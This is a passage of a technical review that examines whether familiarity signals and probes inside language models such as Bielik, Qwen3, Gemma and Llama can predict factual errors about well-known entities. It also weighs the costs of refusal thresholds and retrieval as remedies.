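Brzezinka's first study covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented entities in each domain, for a total of 504 prompts per model. Each prompt asks in Polish for one sentence saying who the person is or what the place is. The four models have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Developers made the 7-billion-parameter model by cutting down a larger Bielik model and training the result to imitate the original, so it differs from the others in more than size.

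Brzezinka read each model's activity at the last prompt token, both with a linear probe and with two measures that need no training. These two describe how widely a layer's activity spreads over the neurons inside its multi-layer perceptron. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, then:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

concentration = Σ pᵢ²

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is neuron i's share of the layer's total squared activity. If k neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the concentration is 1/k and the entropy is log k. The concentration is therefore 0.1 for ten such neurons and 0.001 for a thousand. Brzezinka started from the idea that a model uses few neurons to retrieve knowledge and many to improvise.

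The measures separated famous from invented names in every domain and at every model size. Some of this separation could have come from picking the best layer, because the best of several dozen layers will score well even on meaningless labels. Brzezinka therefore shuffled the labels thousands of times and repeated the search for the best layer after each shuffle. The AUROC exceeded 0.74 in fewer than 5% of these runs, while the values with the real labels were 0.95 or higher.

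A more serious weakness is that the results for the two untrained measures depend partly on a choice made during the analysis. A few neurons can have extreme activity whatever the prompt, so Brzezinka capped the top 1% of values. He tried other caps only in the smallest model, where this setting gave the best result of four. The best AUROC from entropy ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 across the settings, so the signal was present at every setting, but its strength varied.

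Probes also transferred well between domains, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model. The large drops all involved cities, where the question used "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka asked about cities and writers with the same wording, a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly. A probe trained on cities still did less well on writers, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.98. So the signal reflects something general about familiar names, although a probe can also pick up the form of the question.

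It also does not reflect familiarity alone. The untrained measures separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, even though the models presumably knew almost nothing about either group. Brzezinka treats this as an upper limit on how much the names' spelling and plausibility contribute.

### Correct answers about famous athletes

Brzezinka graded answers only for athletes. Each model was sampled five times per athlete, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers about famous athletes. Under the strict scheme, the judge decided whether the answer was factually correct. Under the lenient scheme, the answer had to get the athlete's identity and sport right, and any invented major achievement counted as an error, but omissions and cut-off sentences did not.

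| Bielik model | Famous or invented, untrained measures (AUROC, four domains) | Famous or invented, probe (AUROC, four domains) | Athletes with five correct answers, strict | Athletes with five acceptable answers, lenient | Single answers that failed, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 43–65% |
| 4.5B | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 23–29% |
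| 7B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 18–26% |
| 11B | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 7–8% |

The last column is calculated from Brzezinka's counts of athletes with five, at least four and at least three acceptable answers. It gives ranges because those counts don't show how many acceptable answers the athletes with fewer than three had. Of these figures, it is the closest to the error rate a user would see. An athlete fails if any of the five answers is unacceptable, so 21% of athletes failed in the largest model although only 7 to 8% of its answers were unacceptable.

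Reliability improves greatly with model size, while recognition looks the same in all four models. Telling a real footballer such as Lewandowski from an invented one is so easy that even the smallest model scores near the maximum, so, as Brzezinka notes, the test cannot show whether recognition also improves with size.

Two Gemma-4 models tested as a control also showed strong recognition but answered unreliably. Probes separated famous entities, including athletes, from obscure ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. But under the strict scheme, the smaller model answered correctly in all five attempts for only 3 of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger model for 7. Many of these athletes are famous mainly in Poland, so Gemma may not have recognised all of them. In the follow-up study, the strict judge marked most of Gemma's refusals as correct, so the larger model's seven successes may include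 athletes it refused to describe.

### Does the signal find the errors among famous names?

If the familiarity signal also measured reliability, it should separate the famous athletes a model describes well from those it describes badly. Brzezinka tested this with three definitions of a good result, which required all five answers, at least four, or at least three to be acceptable. Each cell below gives the probe's AUROC, then the AUROC from the same procedure after the labels were shuffled once, then the number of athletes out of 42 for whom the model's answers fell short of the definition.

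| Bielik model | All five acceptable | At least four | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.68; shuffled 0.81; 36 failed | 0.82; shuffled 0.67; 31 failed | 0.58; shuffled 0.68; 23 failed |
| 4.5B | 0.76; shuffled 0.68; 26 failed | 0.81; shuffled 0.68; 17 failed | 0.80; shuffled 0.71; 6 failed |
| 7B | 0.71; shuffled 0.82; 18 failed | 0.90; shuffled 0.73; 12 failed | 0.77; shuffled 0.79; 8 failed |
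| 11B | 0.93; shuffled 0.74; 9 failed | 0.81; shuffled 0.87; 5 failed | no score; 1 failed |

In five of the eleven cells with a score, the probe did worse on the real labels than on shuffled ones. The paper's list of contributions mentions only one such case. Three of the five have at least eight failures and eight successes, which was Brzezinka's minimum for taking a cell seriously. One of those three, from the smallest model, is the most evenly divided cell in the grid, with 23 failures and 19 successes, and the probe scored only 0.58 on it.

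The results for the 7-billion-parameter model also look more like noise than a stable signal. Relaxing the definition from five acceptable answers to four moves six athletes from one group to the other, and the AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.90. Relaxing it again moves four more, and the AUROC falls to 0.77. The 4.5-billion-parameter model is the exception, since its probe beat the shuffled labels under all three definitions, though never by more than about 0.13.

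Brzezinka compared the largest model's 0.93 with a single shuffle, which is a weak comparison because it shows only one of the results that chance can produce. For famous against invented athletes, with 42 names in each group, Brzezinka ran 1,000 shuffles for this model's probe, and 5% of them scored above 0.73. The 0.93 comes from groups of only 9 and 33 athletes, where chance results spread about 1.7 times as widely, so the same threshold would be roughly 0.90. This extrapolation is rough, but it supports Brzezinka's decision to call the 0.93 suggestive. The largest model may carry a weak signal of which famous athletes it will describe correctly, and a test with a few hundred athletes could easily confirm or refute it.

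The untrained measures did no better. Under the strictest definition in the largest model, they reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. They performed best at the layer next to the input, where the model has barely begun to process the name, which also suggests noise.

### From famous names to a scale of popularity

The famous athletes were chosen by hand, so the first study cannot show how errors change as names become less well known. For the follow-up, Brzezinka took 300 real entities from Wikidata in each of the same four domains and divided them into deciles by page views on Polish Wikipedia over twelve months. Adding 60 invented names per domain brought the total to 1,440. Brzezinka tested twelve models from four families, including PLLuM, whose developers had trained existing models further on Polish text.

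How closely the familiarity score follows popularity seems to depend more on exposure to Polish text than on model size. Among the Bielik models, the rank correlation between score and popularity rose from 0.35 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.57 at 11 billion. Among the Qwen3 models, it rose only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion to 0.11 at 14 billion. The best evidence comes from two PLLuM models, which were made by further training existing models on Polish text. This training raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other, without changing their size or architecture.

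For the largest model in each family, Brzezinka then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge five answers about each of 240 real entities, 24 per decile. Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least-viewed decile to 68% in the most-viewed, so about a third of its answers were wrong even for the most popular names. In the most-viewed decile, 43% of PLLuM-12B's answers and 16% of Qwen3-14B's were correct. Gemma-4-12B often refused to answer, and only 25% of the answers it gave about that decile were correct.

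These figures are imprecise because each decile has only 24 entities. If a model's five answers about one entity are usually all right or all wrong, the 95% range around Bielik's 68% runs from about 49 to 87%. The upward trend is more certain than any single figure. A second judge, GPT-5.2, regraded a fifth of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them, which is 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. By its grades, Bielik's correctness rose with popularity almost as consistently.

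It is unclear how many of the wrong answers in the top decile are known-entity errors, because Brzezinka did not set a cut-off for recognition and count the errors above it. A writer in the top tenth of this sample may be far less famous than Lewandowski, so some of the wrong answers may concern names that Bielik barely recognises. If so, the error rate for recognised names would be lower than a third.

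Brzezinka's main evidence that familiarity predicts errors beyond what page views and domain predict comes from comparing fits with and without the familiarity score. Adding the score significantly improved the fit for Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001). One sentence in the same section of the preprint still describes the question as open, but it may be left over from an earlier draft.

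The Bielik result is more useful than the Qwen3 result. Qwen3 gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of the 240 real entities, so a few unusual names could drive its result. A small p-value also does not show how much the score adds.

### What a "who is" question measures

Both studies use general questions about who or what the entity is, so a model can leave out facts it hasn't learned. For example, a model that has never learned where Lewandowski made his league debut can describe him without mentioning it, and the judge will find nothing wrong. A model could therefore do well in Brzezinka's test but badly on questions about particular attributes, such as where a player made his debut.

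The format can also make a model look worse than it is, because one false detail makes an otherwise correct sentence count as wrong. If each answer made four claims, each with an independent 91% chance of being true, about 68% of the answers would be entirely correct, which is Bielik's result for the top decile. So a model can get a third of its sentences wrong while getting fewer than a tenth of its claims wrong. Brzezinka did not count the claims, and longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake.

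The judges also add uncertainty. A check of 615 lenient verdicts from the first study found two anomalies. In one, the lenient judge rejected an answer that credited the sprinter Ewa Swoboda with a European indoor title in 2018, while the strict judge accepted it. There were no such championships that year, so the lenient judge was probably right. Two in 615 is a low rate, but every judge in that study was a Claude model, so a gap in Claude's knowledge of Polish sport would affect both the lenient and strict verdicts. Both studies are also preprints by a single author. The exact counts may be wrong, but the large difference between the smallest and largest Bielik models should remain.

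### Several questions about the same entity

Asking the same model many separate questions about each entity would give a better estimate. In the largest test of this kind, the questions about each entity differ only in the year. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States between 1980 and 2022. They counted figures within 10% of the true revenue as correct and all other figures as hallucinations, and they grouped answers without a figure separately.

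In the question "What was the revenue of [company] in financial year [year]?", the year comes after the name, so a familiarity signal read at the end of the name would be identical for 1995 and 2017. But Llama-3-70B gave a correct figure for 54% of companies in 2017 and 6% in 1995, although some of this difference may be because the set of listed companies changed.

The models gave more correct figures for larger companies, and also more false ones. For the four models tested on the full set, including GPT-4o, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct figure by 2.5 to 3.6 and the odds of a false figure by 1.1 to 1.8. Both odds can rise only if the model gives a figure more often. When Shah and colleagues counted the years for each company separately, the most valuable companies tended to have many years with a correct figure from Llama-3-70B and many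 with a false one.

This is what we would expect if recognising a name makes a model more likely to answer, whether or not it has the particular fact. But the study did not examine the models' internal workings, and market value is only a proxy for recognition. The odds of a correct figure also rose much faster with market value than the odds of a false one, so the models' figures were probably still more reliable for large companies. Because revenue often changes slowly, a model could pass the 10% test by giving the figure for an adjacent year. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

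The most useful evidence on newer models comes from Calderon and colleagues, who test models on up to three facts from each Wikipedia page. Gemini-3-Pro's failures on popular pages are mostly false answers, because the grading excludes responses in which the model declines to answer.

The reverse questions inflate the failure rates of 16% and 5% as estimates of known-entity errors, while using only facts from Wikipedia may lower them. Wang and Song found similar rates of mismatch with Wikidata on occupation and country. But up to three facts per page, or two attributes per person, are too few to show how a model's errors are distributed across everything one might ask about an entity.

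Some researchers instead have the model list everything it can about an entity. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined GPTKB, a large collection of facts drawn from GPT-4.1 in this way. Its accuracy was lower than common factual tests of GPT-4.1 would suggest, but it was no lower for less popular entities. This can be compatible with Brzezinka's popularity gradient, despite the apparent conflict, because a model that chooses which facts to list can give only the few facts it has about an obscure person.

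The same audit looked at relations that should hold in both directions, such as marriage. Where the collection had one direction but not the other, GPT-4.1 supplied the missing half only 9% of the time, even though it had already stated the other half. It gave no answer 13% of the time and a false one 78% of the time. These figures cover only cases where the collection already had a gap, and the audit found that some relations, such as "founder", had been wrongly treated as holding in both directions.

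These lists also depend heavily on the prompt. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested several recent models on the same 500 entities. DeepSeek V3.2 produced an average of 178 statements per entity with a prompt based on Wikidata and fewer than 10 with a more constrained version, while GPT-5.4 averaged 14 and 7 with the same two prompts. With the first prompt, DeepSeek made 4,095 statements about a single entity. An error rate calculated from such lists would depend on how far the prompt pushes the model beyond the statements it makes first. Errors about known entities are likely to be most common among the statements it would otherwise have left out.

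## Do probes that take account of the relation do better?

A single familiarity score cannot distinguish between questions about the same entity. A probe can in principle, if it has separate weights for each relation or reads the model's activity after the whole question. Probes of the second kind predict wrong answers better than chance, but no published study appears to have checked whether they beat a simple estimate based on the entity's familiarity and the relation's general difficulty. They also do much worse on wrong answers that come from real associations with the name.

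### Two kinds of probe

A relation-specific probe reads the hidden state at the final entity token, as a familiarity signal does, but has separate weights for each relation. A question-level probe reads the last prompt token and can use the same weights for every question, because the hidden state there already depends on the relation.

| | Relation-specific probe | Question-level probe |
|---|---|---|
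| **Where it reads** | final entity token | last prompt token |
| **What the state can contain** | signs of which attributes the model has stored | the whole question and whatever the model has retrieved for it |
| **Labels it needs** | for one relation, whether the model knows the attribute of each entity | whether the model answered each question correctly |
| **What a new relation requires** | a new probe and new labels | possibly nothing, if the probe transfers |

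A relation-specific probe can score many attributes from one reading of the name, before anyone asks a question. But it can miss failures that happen later in the model's computation, as KEEN did when further training impaired Llama 2's later layers. This matters more for recent large models because when they fail on popular subjects, they have usually stored the fact but can't retrieve it.

A question-level probe could detect such a failure if it reads a late enough layer. Geva and colleagues found that information from the relation reaches the last prompt token before information from the name does. A probe in an early layer may therefore read a state that reflects the question but not yet the answer.

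The labels also differ in what they mean. A question-level probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right, so one graded answer per question is a natural label. A relation-specific probe is supposed to detect knowledge, and one answer is a poor measure of that. Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that a model can produce a wrong answer while giving the right one a higher probability, because it picks its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer a to a question q is a product over its tokens:

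P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) · P(a₂ | q, a₁) · P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) · …

A likely first token can lead the model into an answer that is unlikely as a whole. One proposal is to measure knowledge by whether the model scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is worded. For a footballer's debut club, this means comparing the scores for the club's full name and its usual short form with the scores for other clubs' names. Labels based on this test take more work to produce, but they would keep a relation-specific probe from treating a wrong answer as a missing fact when the model does know the fact.

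### A fair test

A question-level probe can score well without any information about a particular fact. It only has to notice that the name is famous and that the question asks for something models usually know. The following baseline does the same two things openly, for an entity e and a relation r:

s(e, r) = f(e) + d(r)

Here f(e) is a familiarity score, such as the model's predicted mean accuracy on the entity. The second term, d(r), is the model's average accuracy on relation r across the training entities, minus its average accuracy on all relations, so it is positive for easy relations and negative for hard ones.

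The next table shows this baseline's scores for four invented footballers. The number in brackets after each relation is d(r), and the tick or cross shows whether the model's answer is right.

| | f(e) | Country (+0.3) | Birthplace (+0.1) | Debut club (−0.1) | First coach (−0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0.7 | 1.0 ✓ | 0.8 ✗ | 0.6 ✓ | 0.4 ✗ |
| Player B | 0.6 | 0.9 ✓ | 0.7 ✓ | 0.5 ✓ | 0.3 ✗ |
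| Player C | 0.4 | 0.7 ✓ | 0.5 ✓ | 0.3 ✗ | 0.1 ✗ |
| Player D | 0.3 | 0.6 ✓ | 0.4 ✗ | 0.2 ✗ | 0.0 ✗ |

The eight right and eight wrong answers make 64 right-wrong pairs. The baseline orders 58 of them correctly, for a pooled AUROC of 0.91, whereas familiarity alone would get 0.63. All six misordered pairs include the wrong answer about Player A's birthplace. He is the most familiar of the four and birthplaces are fairly easy, so this answer gets the third-highest score of the 16. A user would also be least likely to suspect this error.

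The within-entity AUROC looks just as good. For two questions about the same player, the familiarity term cancels:

s(e, r₁) − s(e, r₂) = d(r₁) − d(r₂)

Only the difficulty of the relations is left, and it orders 13 of the 14 within-player pairs correctly, or 0.93. A probe with access to the relation therefore has to beat 0.93 in this example, rather than the 0.5 that a familiarity signal alone always scores within an entity. It can do so only by detecting the gap in what the model knows about Player A.

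Players A and C allow a stricter comparison. The model can correctly give A's debut club but not his birthplace, and C's birthplace but not his debut club. The baseline ranks the two relations in the same order for both players, so whatever the values of d, it orders them correctly for one player and incorrectly for the other. Every additive baseline therefore scores exactly 0.5 on crossed pairs like these. A probe that reliably does better must use some information about the combination of entity and relation.

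The test entities also have to be new to the probe. If the training data include other questions about Player A, the probe could learn from their labels what the model tends to get wrong about him. The baseline should also average a relation's difficulty over one type of entity. The model may find birthplaces easier for footballers than for screenwriters, so a probe could beat a baseline that averages over both just by recognising the profession.

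### A latent for uncertainty

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a question-level signal in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. They read the latents for known and unknown entities at the name. They also searched for latents that differ between right and wrong answers, and read these after the question, at the formatting that marks the start of the model's reply, because they hypothesised that the model collects information about the whole question there.

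They used chat models and dropped every question that the model refused to answer. This makes the test harder, because the model has already declined some of the most obviously risky questions, and more useful, because only the remaining errors reach a user. For each latent, they compared its average activation μ on right and wrong answers, relative to its spread σ and the number of answers n:

t = (μ(right) − μ(wrong)) / √(σ²(right)/n(right) + σ²(wrong)/n(wrong))

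This statistic uses how strongly a latent activates, while the separation score for entities only counts how often it is active. The researchers again chose the latent whose worst result across entity types was the best.

In Gemma 2B IT, a small chat model from the generation before Gemma 2, the chosen latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The researchers saw a similar separation in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The latent is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation or that police have not disclosed a man's condition, so it is a more convincing signal of uncertainty than a direction fitted to the answers would be.

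They also report an F1 score of 72 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that the method flags. It depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. A rule that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 67 if half the answers were wrong and 72 if 56% were, so the AUROC is more informative.

The AUROC of 0.732 pools films, cities and songs, leaving out players because the model refused nearly all questions about them. For cities, a rule that predicted right answers about the country and wrong ones about the elevation would probably do well without any information about the particular city. Familiarity could also raise the score, since the entities range from famous to obscure. The researchers had several graded answers per entity, as the fair test requires, but they reported neither a within-entity AUROC nor an additive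 baseline. The latent may detect individual gaps in the model's knowledge, but it could reach a pooled 0.732 without doing so.

The researchers also split prompts rather than entities into training and test sets, so the same film could appear in both. This overlap matters less than it would for a trained probe, because they used the training set only to choose among the autoencoder's existing latents.

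### Probes that read the whole question

The question-level design goes back at least to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave Anthropic models an extra output, P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. The output exists at every token, but they trained and read it only at the last token of the question. They also tried training a model to state its confidence in words, from 0% to 100%, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gain. Their examples include scores from a model with 52 billion parameters on questions whose answers it obviously should or should not know, which are easy for a familiarity signal too. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports that P(IK) had trouble with new kinds of task. That paper tested a simpler version of the idea on six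 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Their probe is a single direction. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the question over all questions that the model answered correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They trained the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of varied trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to other question sets, including one on the birth years of notable people, one on which country a city is in, and one on which country won a given Olympic event in a given year.

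For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the questions alone. Its input is a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate model produces from the text, so it doesn't use the activity of the model under test. Each cell gives the probe's AUROC, then the text classifier's.

| | Trivia | Birth years | Countries of cities | Olympic winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
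| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.63 |

The text classifier is a rough substitute for the additive baseline, because the text states the relation, and a classifier that recognises many names can also infer something of the entity's fame. On trivia, it beat the probe for five of the six models. The hidden states may still contain at least as much information as the text, because the probe is deliberately crude, using only one direction between two averages, while the text classifier could fit its training questions much more closely. The result does show that an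 AUROC of about 0.8 on varied questions is possible without reading the model's internal activity.

On birth years and cities, the probe did better for every model. These results are good evidence that the hidden state contains information about which facts this particular model has, and that a direction learned from trivia transfers to other facts. They provide little evidence about gaps in a model's knowledge of a single entity, because each of the two sets, like Brzezinka's test of famous athletes, has only one question per entity and so no pairs to compare. Each set also has only one relation, so d(r) is the same for every question and the additive baseline reduces to familiarity, which could explain the whole result.

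Individual scores fit this reading. For Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores include the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Among the highest-scoring wrong answers is a birth year for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, that is ten years too late. This looks like a known-entity error that the probe missed. Another high-scoring answer marked wrong is for the painter Kazimir Malevich, whose correct birth year is listed as 1962 in the paper's table. Malevich died in 1935, so either the label or the table is wrong.

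The Olympic questions come closer to varying the relation. A model may recognise the 1948 Games and still not know who won the men's team gymnastics. For five of the six models, the probe did worse here than on trivia, birth years or cities. These questions are also harder in general, so the drop does not show that the probe is missing the combination of event and year. The probe did best on the largest model, at 0.77. For Qwen, it did worse than the text classifier, although the paper's discussion calls the probe the strongest method on this set.

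Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a separate direction on each set. A direction trained only on birth years is close to a relation-specific probe, except that it reads the end of the question instead of the end of the name. The directions from the smaller sets were mostly perpendicular to one another, though those for birth years and cities were less so. The researchers suggest that some of these directions capture cues specific to one set rather than correctness. If so, a probe trained on one relation may learn for which kinds of people the model tends to answer correctly, and that pattern will not carry over to another relation.

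The direction trained on trivia also transferred better as a ranking than as a yes-or-no warning. With a cut-off chosen on trivia, its accuracy on birth years was 0.51 to 0.64, depending on the model. A direction and cut-off learned from birth years reached 0.65 to 0.79. A system covering many relations might therefore need labelled questions for each one, even if it uses a single direction for all of them. A modest number could be enough, since about 160 training questions gave fairly stable results on trivia.

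The AUROCs also count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, whereas Ferrando and colleagues left refusals out. In the models that gave such answers, the answers clustered at the low end of the probe's scale, below ordinary wrong answers. This supports reading the direction as confidence, but including these answers also makes the task easier, and a system needs no warning about an answer that is already "I don't know".

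### Probes trained or balanced by relation

Few studies handle the relation explicitly. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) comes close to the labels that the fair test needs. It follows the design of Ferrando and colleagues, covering football players, films, cities and songs, but labels each combination of entity and relation as known or forgotten instead of giving each entity one label. A fact counts as known if the model assigns a high score to the first token of the correct attribute. If the model knows a film's director but not its running time, the film provides one example of each class, whereas the earlier rule might have marked the whole film as known. The paper also reports that the wording of some sentence templates created spurious correlations, so a question-level probe can learn the template along with the relation.

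*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) removes the average effect of the relation in another way. It studies whether a model will complete a sentence with something specific, such as a named city, or something generic. It uses equal numbers of specific and generic completions for each relation, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising the relation. The probe was at chance in the early layers but reached a high AUROC in later layers, and it did better in a 12-billion-parameter model than in a 1.4-billion-parameter one.

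This is a good test design, and it suggests that a hidden state can predict something about the answer beyond the average for its relation. But the probe predicts how specific the answer will be, and errors about known entities are often specific. The test is also balanced by relation but not by entity. If the model tends to be specific about familiar people and vague about unfamiliar ones, a familiarity signal would have some success on the same data. The study trained a separate probe to predict whether an entity had occurred in the training text, and that probe also worked well.

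The relation-aware probes in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* instead identify which relation a model is recalling. They work best on what individual attention heads add to the last token, so a question-level probe has the access to the relation that it needs. But recognising that a question is about a debut club is the easy part of the problem, and the additive baseline already covers it. Ravfogel and colleagues built relation-specific readouts at the name but did not test them on missing facts.

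### Wrong answers that draw on real associations

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the main evidence against relying on such probes. They argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether the result is true. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is false, but because the model used a real association, its internal activity may look much the same as when the answer is right.

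The paper's example of a right answer shows how easy the mistake is to make. It gives "Chicago" as the correct completion of "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but Obama taught in Chicago and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe a mechanism that could produce such answers. Some attention heads extract the same attributes from a name whatever the question is. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a head still extracts "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, apparently without regard to the subject. The model adds these contributions. For Obama's birthplace, "Chicago" could get support both as a word associated with Obama and as the name of a city, even if nothing in the model connects it with his birth. Some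 heads also favour the correct attribute over the alternatives, but when their contribution is weak or missing, the model can give a wrong answer that both the name and the relation support.

Cheang and colleagues tested their claim on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 12,293 questions, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They chose these four relations because each has one checkable answer that is hard to guess from the person's name.

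To classify the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the last prompt token to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution over next tokens, P, and the new one, Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. A large JS value means the prediction depended heavily on the name. The researchers used the average JS value for right answers as the cut-off. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations and those below it unassociated hallucinations.

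Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Right answers and associated errors were both more common for popular people.

| Share of Llama's answers | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Even among the most popular people, only 14 of every 48 errors (29%) were associated hallucinations, so these are not the same as known-entity errors. Many of the other 34 may also concern people the model recognises, but with an answer that depends little on the name, such as a common first name for a spouse. Errors like that may be easier to detect.

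The researchers trained linear probes to separate right answers from each type of error, using 2,000 training and 400 test examples for each. They compared the probes with the answer's probability and with Wikipedia page views. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| What the detector reads | Associated errors against right answers | Unassociated errors against right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
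| Attention from the last prompt token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Familiarity could account for most of the probes' performance in the right-hand column, since page views alone reach 0.87 there. The selection of errors also raises the probes' scores. Every unassociated error has a below-average dependence on the name, while the right answers include the full range, so any feature linked to that dependence will separate the two groups to some extent.

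The left-hand column is closer to the problem of known-entity errors. Page views predict no better than chance there, so the person's popularity cannot explain the probes' results. The model was about as confident in associated errors as in right answers, yet a question-level probe still reached 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72). This signal is weak but clearly above chance. The claim that internal states mainly reflect recall is therefore better supported than the stronger claim that they contain nothing about truth.

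Part of the 0.69 may come from the probe detecting the relation, if one of the four relations was more common among Llama's associated errors than among its right answers. The researchers did not report the additive baseline or results for each relation, so the contribution of individual gaps could be smaller than 0.69 suggests. On the other hand, a different layer might have given a better result. The researchers read the last prompt token only in the model's final layer, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got their best results for the similar Llama 3.1 8B in a middle layer.

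The detector's signal is weak, so its warnings are often wrong. At one threshold, it caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of right answers. For the most popular people, the model gave 52 right answers for every 14 associated errors. With that mix, the detector would raise about 17 false alarms for every 8 correct warnings.

The researchers also tried to train the models to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse when it lacked the fact about a familiar name than when it knew the fact. Training on associated errors themselves raised the refusal rate on them only to 33%.

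Each of these experiments used one or two modest-sized models from 2023 or 2024 and only four relations, three of which ask for a family member. A larger model may separate associated errors from right answers more clearly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's better result on Olympic questions is slight evidence for this.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to compare an entity-level familiarity signal with a relation-aware probe on the same entities using a within-entity measure. Cheang and colleagues come closest, with probes that read the model's state at the name and at the last prompt token for the same questions. On associated errors, the AUROC for Llama was 0.65 at the name and 0.69 at the last prompt token, with slightly overlapping 95% intervals. For Mistral, it was 0.57 or 0.59 at the name, depending on which of the paper's two tables is used,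 and 0.63 at the last prompt token.

The improvement of 0.04 to 0.06 over the probe at the name does not show how much a probe gains by taking account of the relation, because both probes could do so. The probe at the name was not an ordinary familiarity signal, since the researchers trained it on right and wrong answers to individual questions. They also used prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is", where the relation comes before the name, so the hidden state at the end of the name can already depend on it. The small improvement could even mean that the state at the name contains most of the usable signal when the question has already mentioned the relation.

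If the order were reversed so that the name came before the relation, as in "[Person] is the child of", the probe at the name would have a within-entity AUROC of exactly 0.5. The probe at the last prompt token could then do better, and comparing it with the additive baseline would show how much of the improvement came only from some relations being harder than others.

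## What can a system do about the errors that remain?

A system can use a stricter threshold and answer only when the familiarity score is very high. This prevents errors about well-known entities, but it also blocks correct answers about them. If a model correctly answers a share m of the questions about an entity, refusing them all loses m / (1 − m) correct answers for each error prevented.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Correct answers lost per error prevented |
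|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 84% | 5.3 |
| 95% | 19 |

The last two rows are close to Gemini-3-Pro's results on facts from popular Wikipedia pages, without and with reasoning respectively. A stricter threshold therefore becomes a worse trade-off as models improve.

The system could search for documents instead of refusing. An unnecessary search takes extra time and money, but the user still gets an answer. Supplied text can also correct errors about famous people, as Hu and colleagues found when they gave models profiles of both scientists. But to catch those errors with only a familiarity score, the system would have to run a search for every question about a famous person.

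### Making familiar names look unfamiliar

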